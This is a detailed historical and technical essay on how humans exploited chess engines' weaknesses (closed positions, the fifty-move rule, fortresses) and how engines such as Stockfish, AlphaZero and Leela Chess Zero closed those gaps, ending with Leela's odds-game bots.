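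The balance changed within a year. In October 2004 three grandmasters, including Veselin Topalov, then fifth in the world, played three engines in Bilbao and lost 8½–3½. Fritz, running on a laptop, and Hydra, a special-purpose machine in Abu Dhabi, each scored 3½ out of 4. The only human win was by 14-year-old Sergey Karjakin, against the engine Junior.

David Levy, who had won his bet in 1978, reported on the event in *Bilbao Man vs Machine* (Levy, 2004). He thought the score exaggerated the gap because most of the grandmasters seemed poorly prepared, even though they could have bought and studied two of the three engines. He also described a problem that preparation would not solve. A grandmaster might play superbly on 95% of his moves and choose the second- or third-best move on the rest. Another grandmaster would often make up for this with slips of his own, but a top engine made so few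 that a single human mistake could decide the game. In the last round Karjakin had a winning position against Fritz and lost.

In June 2005 Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, played Hydra in London, losing five games and drawing one (ChessBase, *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005). This was the most lopsided result of the period, but it did not test anti-computer play because Adams did not attempt any, according to Chess Scotland (2005).

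The second Bilbao match, in November 2005, is better evidence. Three former champions of FIDE, the international chess federation, lost 8–4 at a slow time control, and several games had blocked centres. ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) reprints Levy's reports. In the first round, Rustam Kasimdzhanov had a King's Indian with a locked centre against Hydra, whose moves seemed to follow no plan beyond placing a knight well. He aimed six pieces at Hydra's king, but had to leave a pawn undefended to bring up the last one. Hydra took the pawn, survived the attack and won. In the third round, Ruslan Ponomariov blocked the centre against Hydra, walked his king to the wrong place and lost quickly. Kasimdzhanov also got a blocked centre against Fritz, but the position opened up and he was glad to draw.

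Ponomariov won the only human victory because of the horizon effect. He was a pawn up against Fritz when he forgot that a pawn can capture *en passant*, a special capture available only right after an opponent's two-square pawn advance, and his position collapsed. On move 39, Fritz then played a bishop move that looked winning but lost by force, too many plies later for Fritz's search to detect. Ponomariov had not steered the game towards this mistake, and he benefited from it only because he had not yet resigned.

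Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006 and lost 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer, he recalled that beating a top program was by then difficult but not totally impossible.

| Year | Match | Humans–engines | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Kramnik and Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 50% |
| 2003 | Kasparov and X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 50% |
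| 2004 | Bilbao teams | 3½–8½ | 29% |
| 2005 | Adams and Hydra | ½–5½ | 8% |
| 2005 | Bilbao teams | 4–8 | 33% |
| 2006 | Kramnik and Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 33% |

None of these matches had more than 12 games, and the players and engines changed between matches, so the differences between the later rows mean little. But after 2003 the humans lost every match in the table, including those where they reached closed positions.

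### Nakamura, Rybka and the fifty-move rule

Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster and one of the best online blitz players, beat Rybka in 2008, when it was the top engine. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* and recalls watching similar games live on the Internet Chess Club.

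The game began with the Grob, a weak opening, but Nakamura did not try to exploit it. Instead, he gave Rybka chances to gain space by advancing its pawns. Engines commonly score such positions higher because pieces have more room behind advanced pawns. Rybka kept advancing until the pawns had locked and neither side could get through.

Nakamura then gave up each of his rooks for a less valuable piece. The rooks were of little use to him with no open files, but Rybka gained two points of material from each trade, and its evaluation now put it well ahead.

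Rybka still could not break through, and both sides moved their pieces back and forth. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. As the limit approached, Rybka opened the position with a pawn move that was a serious mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows why an engine would do this. Suppose the engine scores the locked position at +3. It can also play a pawn break, a pawn move that forces lines open, and it scores the resulting position at +2. The locked position is actually a draw, and the break leaves the engine worse off, at −1.

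While the fifty-move limit lies beyond its search, the engine compares +3 for waiting with +2 for the break, so it waits. Now suppose that it searches 16 plies, or eight moves by each side. Once 42 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, every line in which both sides only wait ends in a draw. The engine's choice becomes

max(0.00, +2) = +2

and it prefers the break. It may still wait for a few moves, because waiting first and breaking later also scores about +2. But it has to break before the limit, and this costs it a position that it could have held for ever.

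The engine applies the rule and scores the draw correctly. But it wrongly scores the locked position at +3 and the break at +2, because it counts material that has no use on a locked board. If it scored them at 0 and −1, it would accept the draw.

After the break, Rybka could still have drawn with a fortress, a position that the side with less material can hold indefinitely because the opponent cannot break through. Copeland notes that Rybka missed this in severe time trouble. Three minutes over 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move, so its search must have been very shallow by then. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

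### The same flaw in slower games

Junior had behaved similarly at the slow time control in Bilbao in 2005. In the last round, Ponomariov reached an almost completely closed position against it by move 18. Junior evaluated the position as slightly in its favor, so its operator, Amir Ban, played on. According to *8:4 final score for the machines* (Levy, 2005), Ponomariov moved a couple of pieces back and forth for almost 50 moves, until Junior suddenly advanced its f-pawn.

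According to the moves published in ChessBase's *Bilbao People vs Computers*, the game was close to a draw under the fifty-move rule, as Junior had made 48 moves and Ponomariov 49 since the last pawn move or capture. Junior then pushed its f-pawn one square on move 67 and another on move 69. After this concession Ponomariov, a former FIDE champion with hours to think, started playing for a win, but the advantage changed hands more than once and the game ended in a draw on move 153.

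In 2007 the team behind the engine Zappa deliberately exploited the flaw in a ten-game match against Rybka in Mexico. In the fourth game Zappa had less material but a secure fortress, and around move 100 Rybka's operator offered a draw. Doggers, who was standing beside the board, recounts in *What a way to win* that he asked why Zappa's operator had refused, since Zappa had no winning chances. The operator explained that Rybka rated its own position as better than equal (above 0.00), so it would soon give up a pawn to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. It did, and Zappa eventually won the game. Zappa won the match 5½–4½, so a draw in that game would have left the match tied.

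This was a contest between two engines, but a human made the decisive choice. The operator only had to know how Rybka would choose between a draw and a bad pawn move. He did not have to calculate faster than Rybka or play any moves himself.

An engine could also restart the fifty-move count without weakening its position. In 2004 the blogger Dana Mackenzie played Fritz 7, which he had set below full strength, and reached a blocked position after losing two rooks for lesser pieces. Fritz shuffled its pieces for 49 moves, pushed a pawn, shuffled for 48 more and pushed another. Neither push gave Mackenzie anything to attack, and they drew on move 192. The fifty-move trick wins only if every available pawn move or capture damages the engine's position. Otherwise, the weaker side gets a draw at best.

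Mackenzie later gave a position from that game to the newer Fritz 9 at full strength. After fifteen minutes of analysis, it still scored White 2.6 pawns ahead, though he thought any human could see in fifteen seconds that White had no way to open lines for the rooks. The flaw therefore existed outside blitz, though blitz made it easier to exploit.

### Finding a recipe by repetition

Nakamura developed his method over several games. Copeland, who admits that his memory is a little shaky, recalls that masters such as Nakamura and Alexander Rustemov first scraped draws by closing the position. They then found ways to win through trial and error, while the engine kept repeating its strategic mistakes from earlier games. Shannon had foreseen repeated wins of this kind, but a player did not need to repeat the exact moves as long as the engine kept overvaluing space and material on a locked board.

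Even a draw against an engine could raise a player's online rating. One of Mackenzie's readers had watched Nakamura, then rated 3300, play bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, against an engine rated 3600. The standard formula expects a player rated 300 points lower to score about 15%. A draw counts as 50%, so each one raised Nakamura's rating even if he had been a piece or two behind throughout the game.

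Fast games also let a player try again soon after a failure. If a player needs 20 attempts to find a line that works, the games take at most two hours at three minutes a side. In the second Bilbao match each side had three hours for a full game, so 20 games could take 120 hours, or fifteen eight-hour days. By then the programmers might have changed the engine, and the human could have lost the match through one blunder.

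The famous wins are also a selected sample. People saved Nakamura's 271-move game because it was extraordinary, and nobody seems to have counted the attempts in which he ran out of time or the board opened up. The game proves that Rybka had a flaw a human could exploit, but it is weak evidence of how often the method worked. Kramnik's wins in Bahrain are much stronger evidence of competitive strength, because he won two of eight games at a slow time control and could not discard the games he failed to win.

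### Milov's match at odds, 2008

In September 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, beat Rybka 4½–3½ at 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. Rybka gave him odds in most of the games. Kaufman, who wrote Rybka's opening book and hosted the match at his home, reports the results in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (2008).

Milov, who was rated 2705, had White as his only advantage in two games, and he lost one and drew the other. In two more, he had White and Rybka started without its f-pawn, and he drew one and won one. In the last four, Rybka started without a rook and Milov without a knight, and he won one and drew three. Kaufman estimated that these odds were worth about 360 rating points on average, and that without them Rybka would perform between 3000 and 3100 against top players.

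Milov's win with an extra pawn followed the old pattern. The position closed early, and he slowly built an attack on the side where he had the extra pawn. Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late to counterattack. Kaufman thought the odds contributed to this, because an engine behind in material often closes the position to improve its chances of a draw. Closing the position is sensible against another engine but risky against a human who plays closed positions better.

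He considered raising Rybka's contempt, a setting that makes an engine score a draw as worse than level. It was set to 50 throughout the match, and he thought a higher value might have prevented some of the blocking moves. But in the locked positions that still arose, more contempt could make the fifty-move problem worse. An engine that scores a draw at −0.5 instead of 0.00 will avoid the draw by breaking open even a position that it scores at −0.3, which makes it more likely to damage its own position.

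Milov believed he now knew Rybka's weaknesses. He thought he could play a competitive match with no odds except the white pieces in every game if he had a copy of the engine, comparable hardware and enough prize money to justify about a month of preparation. Kaufman doubted that any human could score more than about 30% on those terms, especially once the programmers had adjusted Rybka to avoid closed positions more often. He invited sponsors to fund a match to settle the question.

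## How engines closed the gaps, and the fortresses that remain

Kramnik judged that humans had lost all chance against engines by about two years after Milov's match. During this period and afterwards, engines searched deeper, their programmers patched known weaknesses, and from 2017 some engines learned to evaluate positions from games instead of using hand-written rules. Learned evaluation came too late to explain why humans stopped winning, but it had a large effect in positions that engines used to misjudge.

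### What one more ply costs

A plain minimax search examines every line. If each position has 35 legal moves, a search of d plies ends in 35ᵈ final positions, so each extra ply multiplies the work by 35. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with much less work by skipping lines that cannot affect it.

In Shannon's illustration, Black's best replies held White's three moves to +1, −7 and −6. Once the engine has scored the first move at +1, a single reply worth −7 is enough to reject the second, so it can skip Black's other replies to that move. One reply worth −6 rules out the third in the same way. The engine examines 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 leaves instead of nine.

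The saving is greatest when the engine happens to try the best move first in every position. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, it needs one White move at each of White's turns, but all of Black's replies. To prove that White can get no more than that score, it needs all of White's moves, but only one reply to each. Each proof branches on half the plies, and the best line belongs to both, so for an even depth d the number of leaves is

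2 × 35^(d/2) − 1

Two more plies multiply the number of leaves by about 35, so each extra ply multiplies the work by √35, or roughly six, on average. The increase is uneven because going from four plies to five multiplies the leaves by 18, while going from five to six only doubles them.

By this arithmetic, faster hardware can explain only a limited part of engines' improvement. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, can examine more than 500 million on the best hardware, according to its version 18 announcement (2026). Under ideal alpha-beta pruning, searching 2.5 times faster adds ln 2.5 / ln 5.9, or about half a ply, of depth.

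In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik says he found that Fritz on a laptop played better than Deep Blue, which supports the same conclusion. Even the stronger computer he faced in Bahrain examined only three million positions a second. Faster hardware did help ordinary engines, because a computer a thousand times faster searches nearly four plies deeper. But most of the difference between Deep Blue and a modern engine is in the software.

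### Searching fewer moves

According to Stockfish's FAQ, a plain minimax search reaches a depth of only perhaps eight to ten plies, even at millions of positions a second. Alpha-beta pruning can at best roughly double that depth. Modern engines search deeper by dropping branches that look bad, though they may return to them later, and by giving other doubtful moves a shallow search first. They also extend the search after important moves such as checks.

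The branching factor b measures the result. A search to depth d examines bᵈ positions, and for Stockfish 15.1 b falls to about 1.5 at high depths. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the developers' measurements, records that version 17 reached depth 30 from the starting position after searching 6.3 million positions. An ideal alpha-beta search of every legal move to the same depth would need about 3 × 10²³ positions, or about 18 million years at 500 million positions a second. Version 10 needed 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 49.

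Stockfish discards more than 90% of moves, so these depths do not mean that it has examined every line 15 or 25 moves ahead. It sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search would find. The horizon is now much further away but also uneven, because the engine can drop a branch whose consequences lie well within the stated depth.

With selective search, a modern engine can easily search deep enough to find a quiet regrouping that takes 15 plies, provided it doesn't prune the right moves. That depth was far beyond an engine of the 1980s. Which moves the engine prunes depends partly on its evaluation function, so a better evaluation function also improves the search, and nobody can divide the total improvement neatly between the two.

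### Settings for playing humans

Some programmers tried to counter anti-computer play directly. The engine Rebel had an anti-grandmaster setting, and programmers and enthusiasts discussed how such a setting should work in the forum thread *Anti-Human feature*. A programmer posting as lucasart recommended penalising piece exchanges and pairs of pawns that block each other, and using contempt to discourage draws. He thought contempt alone would fail against a human who builds a fence of pawns across the board and shuffles pieces behind it until the fifty-move rule applies.

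Another participant proposed scoring the two sides' pieces differently. The engine might count its own rooks as 5.3 and the human's as 5.0. With one rook each, it scores itself 0.3 ahead, and it loses that lead if the rooks are traded. It would count its own pawns as 0.9 and the human's as 1.1, so each pawn trade gains it 0.2. These values lead the engine to keep its pieces, trade pawns and open the board.

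But false values can cause new mistakes. An engine that counts its own knight as 3.2 and each of the human's pawns as 1.1 will give up the knight for three pawns, worth 3.3, which is often a poor trade. The same participant worried about an engine that threw away its bishops and knights for pawns.

Penalties for blocked pawns can help an engine avoid closed positions, but not play them. If an engine deducts 0.15 for each blocked pair, the four pairs in Kasparov's 2003 win over Fritz would lower its evaluation by 0.6. It would then avoid closing the centre whenever it had an alternative within 0.6 of the best move. Once the centre closed, though, the penalty would apply equally to every move that left the pawns blocked, so it would not help the engine find the right plan.

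Lucasart accepted that an engine with these penalties would lose rating points against other engines. Lyudmil Tsvetkov, another participant, thought programmers should correct the engine's bad judgement instead. He argued that the penalties weakened the engine, failed against attacking players and gave knowledgeable humans a new set of habits to exploit. When lucasart asked for proof that such an engine would be weaker, nobody in the discussion produced any games. Such patches may have removed particular recipes for beating engines, but there is little evidence that they account for much of the engines' overall superiority.

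In the thread *Endgame fortress handling*, one participant suggested a similar fix for fortresses. If the engine is more than three pawns ahead in a line but its score rises by no more than half a pawn between plies 5 and 25, it would switch to a line with a smaller advantage but better winning chances. Another participant remembered a Stockfish test that gradually lowered the score after 30 moves without progress. Lowering the score corrects the engine's overestimate, but it can also make a bad pawn break seem better by comparison, which is how Rybka lost to Nakamura.

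### Evaluations learned from games

In 2017 Google DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a neural network with random settings. For each position, the network gives a probability for every legal move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

AlphaZero searches by running many simulations from the current position. At each step it follows the move a with the highest

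Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found after that move so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N counts visits to the position and n(a) counts visits to the move. C controls how much the program explores. A move gets more attention if it has led to good results, or if the network favours it and the search has hardly tried it yet.

Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's choices and its values match the results of the games. Suppose AlphaZero plays ten games from similar positions in which White has a permanently trapped bishop, and White wins one, draws three and loses six. The average result is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5, and predicting this number minimizes the squared error that training reduces. The network therefore learns to rate White as worse, even if material is level. If enough such positions occur in self-play,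 no programmer has to write a rule about trapped bishops.

Search remained essential. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind study of AlphaZero's blind spots, reports that playing the network's preferred moves without search lowers the engine's rating by about 1000 points.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In 2020, Stockfish 12 instead kept its alpha-beta search and added a small neural network to its evaluation. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, describes a network of only four layers, designed to run fast on an ordinary processor. After each move, Stockfish recalculates only the part of the network's input that has changed. When the developers switched this shortcut off, the engine ran 46% slower and lost about 68 rating points.

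Leela's team also supplied billions of positions for training Stockfish 14 in 2021, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and the Stockfish project can now train networks on over 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. Stockfish, which searches far more positions than Leela, thus gained judgement that Leela had acquired through self-play.

In very fast test games at equal time, Stockfish 12 was between 174 and 217 rating points stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. No other release from version 8 to version 15 gained as many as 100 points over the one before it. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind the neural network. The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023.

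Humans had already lost to engines before Stockfish added a neural network. In the announcement of version 11, the last release before the network, Stockfish's developers estimated that it would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Nobody played such a match to test this, but the estimate fits Kramnik's date of about 2010. Deeper, more selective search and better hand-written evaluation were enough to end human victories in ordinary games.

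### Closed positions and endgames after 2020

A long game from the Top Chess Engine Championship shows how differently engines could play behind locked pawns by then. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that Stockfish, with its new network, beat Leela 54½–45½ in a hundred games in 2020. In the 60th game, three pairs of pawns were blocking each other in the centre by move 14. Stockfish had more space and an open file, but no obvious way to break through.

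Stockfish manoeuvred for well over a hundred moves, tying Leela's queen and one of its rooks to defending weak pawns on the left-hand side. On move 143 it offered a pawn there. Leela took it with the other rook, which left Leela's back row unguarded. Stockfish then attacked on the opposite side, gave up its queen on move 150 and won by promoting a pawn. By contrast, when Fritz faced Kasparov's locked pawns in 2003, it moved its pieces about without a plan.

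The game shows that Stockfish could make progress in a closed position, and that Leela's learned evaluation did not stop it from capturing a pawn there and losing as a result. But this is a single game, chosen for its beauty. Stockfish's score had stayed level for many moves before the breakthrough, and nothing shows that it had planned the finish far in advance.

Endgames also changed because engines can consult tablebases, which store the result of every position with up to seven pieces under perfect play. Six-piece tablebases raised Stockfish's rating by about 16 points in versions 7 to 11, but by only 7 in version 12 and under 3 in version 15. The newer versions apparently already played most of these endgames well without the tables.

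Sadmine and colleagues used tablebases to find the mistakes that engines still made when they chose moves without searching. In a sample of endings with three to five pieces, Stockfish gave up the win in 1.5% of winning positions and Leela in 1.3%. Stockfish's figure may be too high, because the experiment limited the engine's strength. A search of up to 400 positions removed many of both engines' errors in four groups of four-piece positions where their error rates had differed significantly.

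### How Stockfish accepts a change

Volunteers propose most of Stockfish's improvements and test them on Fishtest, a network of computers that people lend to the project. Fishtest plays the modified engine against the current one, usually in fast games first and then in slower ones, and accepts the change only if it does well enough. Top engines draw so often that measuring a small difference takes tens of thousands of games.

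A change to Stockfish has an even chance of passing the slower test if it gains about one rating point, according to the thresholds in Stockfish's data. Making the engine 0.7% faster would be enough. The test readily detects small improvements that affect every game, but it rarely detects large errors that affect only a few games.

Suppose a programmer adds code to Stockfish that recognises fortresses and saves half a point in one game out of a thousand. This raises the engine's score by 0.05 percentage points, or about 0.35 rating points between equal opponents. If the extra code slows the engine by 1%, the slowdown lowers its rating by about 1.4 points. The net effect is a weaker engine, so the change should fail on Fishtest. With that slowdown, the code would have to save half a point in about seven games per thousand to have an even chance of passing.

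How often the flaw matters also depends on the opponent. A human who closed the position in every game might reach a fortress far more often than once in a thousand games. In these tests, however, Stockfish plays another version of itself, which isn't programmed to aim for one. Programmers can therefore leave a flaw they know how to fix, because fixing it would weaken the engine elsewhere.

Joseph Ellis derived the engine Crystal from Stockfish, adding code to detect fortresses and making it prune less aggressively. Its results on difficult positions make it a useful comparison.

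### The Penrose positions

In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published a chess position meant to show a difference between human and computer thinking. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's four pawns. But locked pawns hold the queen and rooks in one corner, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares, where the bishops can never attack it. If White captures a rook instead, that unlocks the pawns and White loses.

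Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 such positions, which they called the Penrose set. It includes two positions by Penrose, variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. An engine solved one of these if its evaluation after searching was close to the true result. They also used 200 positions that enthusiasts on the TalkChess forum had found hard for engines. The table gives the percentage each engine solved with a short search (two minutes or a million simulations) and a long one (20 minutes or 100 million simulations).

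| Engine | Penrose set, short | Penrose set, long | TalkChess set, short | TalkChess set, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30 | 32 | 57 | 74 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42 | 57 | 80 | 88 |
| Crystal | 54 | 58 | 82 | 88 |
| AlphaZero | 41 | 45 | 32 | 66 |
| Diverse AlphaZero team | 42 | 50 | 60 | 78 |

A hundred times more search doubled AlphaZero's score on the TalkChess positions but added only four percentage points on the Penrose set. Stockfish 8, which had a hand-written evaluation, also gained little on the Penrose set from more search. Stockfish 15 did benefit from more time, so deeper search can help with fortresses if the engine has the right evaluation. Crystal's special code gave it a clear lead over Stockfish 15 in short searches but almost none in long ones.

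The researchers then tested why AlphaZero failed, using a weaker version that they could train in less than a day. It solved under 4% of the Penrose set. In Penrose's original position, its network predicted a win for White, but its search then predicted a loss. The researchers trained another copy that began half of its self-play games from positions in the Penrose set and a second puzzle set, without giving it the solutions. This copy solved 96% of the Penrose set.

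To test whether the program had just memorised the positions, the researchers also trained a version on 36 of them and tested it on the other 17, of which it solved 15. But when the 17 held-out positions were Penrose's original and all its variations, AlphaZero solved only two. Training helped with close variants of the examples but hardly helped with a new kind of fortress. Go programmers later met a similar problem when they trained their programs against known attacks.

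This is strong evidence that AlphaZero's method could handle these positions and that its ordinary training didn't include them. AlphaZero gains little by walling itself in during self-play, and the better it gets, the fewer odd positions it reaches. But the jump from 4% to 96% overstates how much a full-strength program had to learn, since fully trained AlphaZero already solved 41% with the same number of simulations.

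The diverse team was an attempt to widen the training without choosing the positions by hand. It consisted of ten players that shared one network, with an extra input to say which of them was playing. Nine received a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The bonus contained the factor

1 − (d/ℓ)³

where d measures how far a player's habits differ from that teammate's and ℓ is a target. The factor is positive while the two are too alike, zero at the target and negative beyond it, so the players had no incentive to become different at any price.

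The gain on the Penrose set was modest. In the long search, at least one player on the team solved 55% of the positions, compared with 45% for ordinary AlphaZero. But the program had to pick one player's answer without knowing the solution, and its selection rule sometimes passed over a correct one. With that rule the team solved only 50%, about the same as its one player without a bonus.

The team was about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero in very fast games with deliberately one-sided openings, where the researchers chose each player by its results in other games from the same opening. Some variety clearly helped, but starting games from the neglected positions improved play in those positions far more.

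### A fortress in 2025 and the next two releases

Fortresses also appear in games between engines. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes one from April 2025. Stockfish, playing White, had an attack on the king and a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and it evaluated its position as practically a certain win, but Leela gave up its queen on move 47.

Stockfish now had a queen and two rooks, but Leela's remaining pieces and pawns covered every square through which they could enter. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves and then sacrificed a rook to break in, but the fortress held and the engines drew after 132 moves. Human players had known about fortresses for decades. In a junior tournament in 1970, the Hungarian player László Hazai gave up his queen for a knight to build one and drew, although his opponent could have won by delaying the capture, according to later analysis.

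Stockfish still won the match against Leela, so this large error in one position mattered little to the overall result. It also took a superhuman opponent to expose the error, since Leela had to survive 46 moves against Stockfish before the fortress became available.

Stockfish's developers report that version 18, released in 2026, detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses significantly better. They credit several refinements, including "Correction History", which adjusts evaluations according to patterns that the search finds. If the network scores a type of position at +3 but searching it keeps producing scores near +1, the engine can lower its first estimate for similar positions later in the search. This correction is also useful in ordinary positions, which would help it pass Fishtest where a dedicated fortress detector might fail.

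The developers do not say how many fortresses version 18 still misjudges, and the figures from Zahavy and colleagues stop at version 15. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 rating points over version 18, and its network has new inputs that describe pairs of pawns. The release announcement does not mention fortresses.

### What a human can still reach

Humans no longer gain an advantage over engines by leaving the opening book. Engine tournaments routinely force both sides to start from unusual, unbalanced openings, because games from normal ones nearly always end in draws, and the engines play these positions far better than any human could. Engines still make occasional errors with trapped pieces, positional sacrifices and quiet manoeuvres, but because of deeper search and learned evaluation, humans can no longer rely on those errors to score points.

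Engines can now plan in many closed positions, and their remaining trouble is mostly with fortresses, where an extra rook or queen has nothing to attack. A human who recognises a fortress may still judge it better than some engines do. This helps someone analysing an existing position much more than a player in a game, who must first reach the fortress.

Reaching a fortress against an engine is hard. If a player had a 5% chance of making a losing mistake on each move, the chance of lasting 40 moves without one would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the engine's moves would also have to allow a fortress. The 5% is invented, and the real figure against a top engine is probably higher. A player who does reach a fortress usually only draws, because a fortress threatens nothing and an engine that correctly evaluates the draw will no longer damage its own position to avoid it.

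Such draws still happen against weaker opponents. Zahavy and colleagues mention that Nakamura drew with Mittens, a chess bot on a popular website, using tactics like those of his 2008 win. Against Stockfish at full strength, they are so rare that its developers consider it almost impossible to rate the engine on the human scale. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a human would first have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

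## 2018 to 2026: engines that give odds and steer the human

In 2018 the grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in very fast chess, scored four points in 44 games against Leela. According to *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, a report by Lichess, the chess site that hosted the match, he drew three of the eight games at one minute a side by building fortresses and waiting for the fifty-move rule. He won only once, at 15 seconds a side, when Leela moved in under a tenth of a second and lost its queen to a simple trick. Leela's network had given the losing move a probability of 90%. Lichess estimated that Leela would have rejected the move after a quarter of a second of search.

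Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without a piece, can make contests between humans and engines close again. They also test an engine on unfamiliar positions. Leela learned chess from games in which both sides began with all their pieces, and those games almost never include an opening position with one knight missing and every other piece on its starting square.

An engine missing a knight would lose games even if it were familiar with such positions, so a poor result at odds doesn't prove that unfamiliarity hurt it. A more useful test compares versions of the engine that start with the same piece missing but were trained differently.

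### Why ordinary engines give odds badly

Leela's developers found that its ordinary networks played worse as they removed more of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* describes missing bishops as the worst case, because the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected pawn weaknesses that a bishop would normally have covered.

A separate problem is that minimax search assumes the opponent will find the best replies. Suppose an engine is a knight down and is choosing between two moves. One trades queens and leaves it three points behind. The other keeps the queens on and leaves it 3.5 points behind if the human finds a difficult reply, but level if the human misses it. If the human finds the reply half the time, the second move leaves the engine only 1.75 points behind on average, but minimax chooses the first because it assumes the human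 will always find the reply.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how the amount of search affected Leela's win rate at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela won 23% of its games when it searched 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and only 25% at 20,000. With more search, it played more like an engine in a normal game, a style that doesn't suit a side that depends on its opponent's mistakes. The developers had therefore capped the search at about 800 positions per move for queen odds.

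### Modelling a fallible opponent

The first remedy was a new kind of contempt setting. Rybka's had only lowered the value of a draw. Leela's network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a setting that adjusts all three for the rating gap between the players. The bot LeelaKnightOdds opened to the public later that year. *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) lists its settings, including assumed ratings of 3300 for the bot and 2800 for the human. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher is expected to score about 95% from a level position, so the bot can still rate a complicated position as promising when it is objectively bad.

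Joshi's search-contempt goes further by changing the search itself. The engine searches its own moves as usual. When it is the opponent's turn, the engine searches the replies normally for a small, fixed number of visits to the position, then freezes each reply's share of those visits. After that it picks replies at random in those proportions, even if its evaluation of them changes.

Suppose the limit is ten visits, and a natural-looking capture gets six of them while a quiet defence gets four. Deeper search then shows that the capture is a mistake, worth +0.8 to Leela, and that the quiet defence leaves Leela at −0.9. An ordinary search would shift its visits to the defence and give the position a value near −0.9. Search-contempt values it at

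0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.9) = +0.12

and may well set the trap. These numbers are invented, but Joshi's results show the benefit. With search-contempt, Leela won 37% of its games at 100 positions per move, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. Extra search now helped because it improved Leela's moves without improving the imagined opponent's.

The developers added search-contempt to the bots in February 2025, and Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online. The method can also cause the engine to blunder, when it plays a move that relies on a mistake the opponent doesn't make. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, wrote in a forum thread that a later version uses part of its search for ordinary calculation to prevent most of these blunders.

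### Networks trained a piece down

The other remedy was to train a strong Leela network further on games that begin with a piece missing. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports 100,000 to 500,000 games per network, whereas AlphaZero used 44 million to learn chess from nothing. A Leela network plays the side with the missing piece, and a network trained to imitate people plays the other. They never swap colours, so the new network learns strong play for one side and human play for the other.

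Two matches give the best evidence of how much this helped. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara won a ten-game match 7–3 against the first LeelaKnightOdds, which used an ordinary network with contempt. Sadler (2024) recounts in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. His rules included exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple and quiet.

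In December 2024 Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, faced a version of the bot with an odds network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares the two players' games at 3+2 (three minutes each plus two seconds per move). Navara won four, lost one and drew one. Liang won none, lost six and drew four. Their scores of 75% and 20% imply that the bot had improved by about 430 rating points.

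That figure is very rough because it comes from two players and 16 games, and Navara's preparation may explain part of it. But other top grandmasters later did about as badly as Liang at the same pace. Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, lost 8½–½ in January 2025.

The earlier version already used contempt to model a weaker opponent, so that alone cannot explain the improvement. The odds network had learned both the unfamiliar positions and the mistakes people make in them, and nobody has separated the two effects. Either way, a fairly small amount of training on the situations the bot would face helped it greatly. AlphaZero had improved in the same way once its training games started from fortresses.

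### More time and larger odds

The table gives the main results, with the human's score first.

| Date | Human side | Leela's handicap | Time control | Score | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | 3+2 games only | 4½–1½ | 75% |
| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 | 17% |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | 3+2 games only | 2–8 | 20% |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ | 56% |
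| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ | 6% |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ | 32% |
| November 2025 | Jerusalem players | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 | 29% |
| March 2026 | Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 20–14 | 59% |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares Aleksandr Lenderman's unofficial match with three earlier knight-odds matches in which grandmasters beat the engine Komodo Dragon by ten wins to three, with eight draws.

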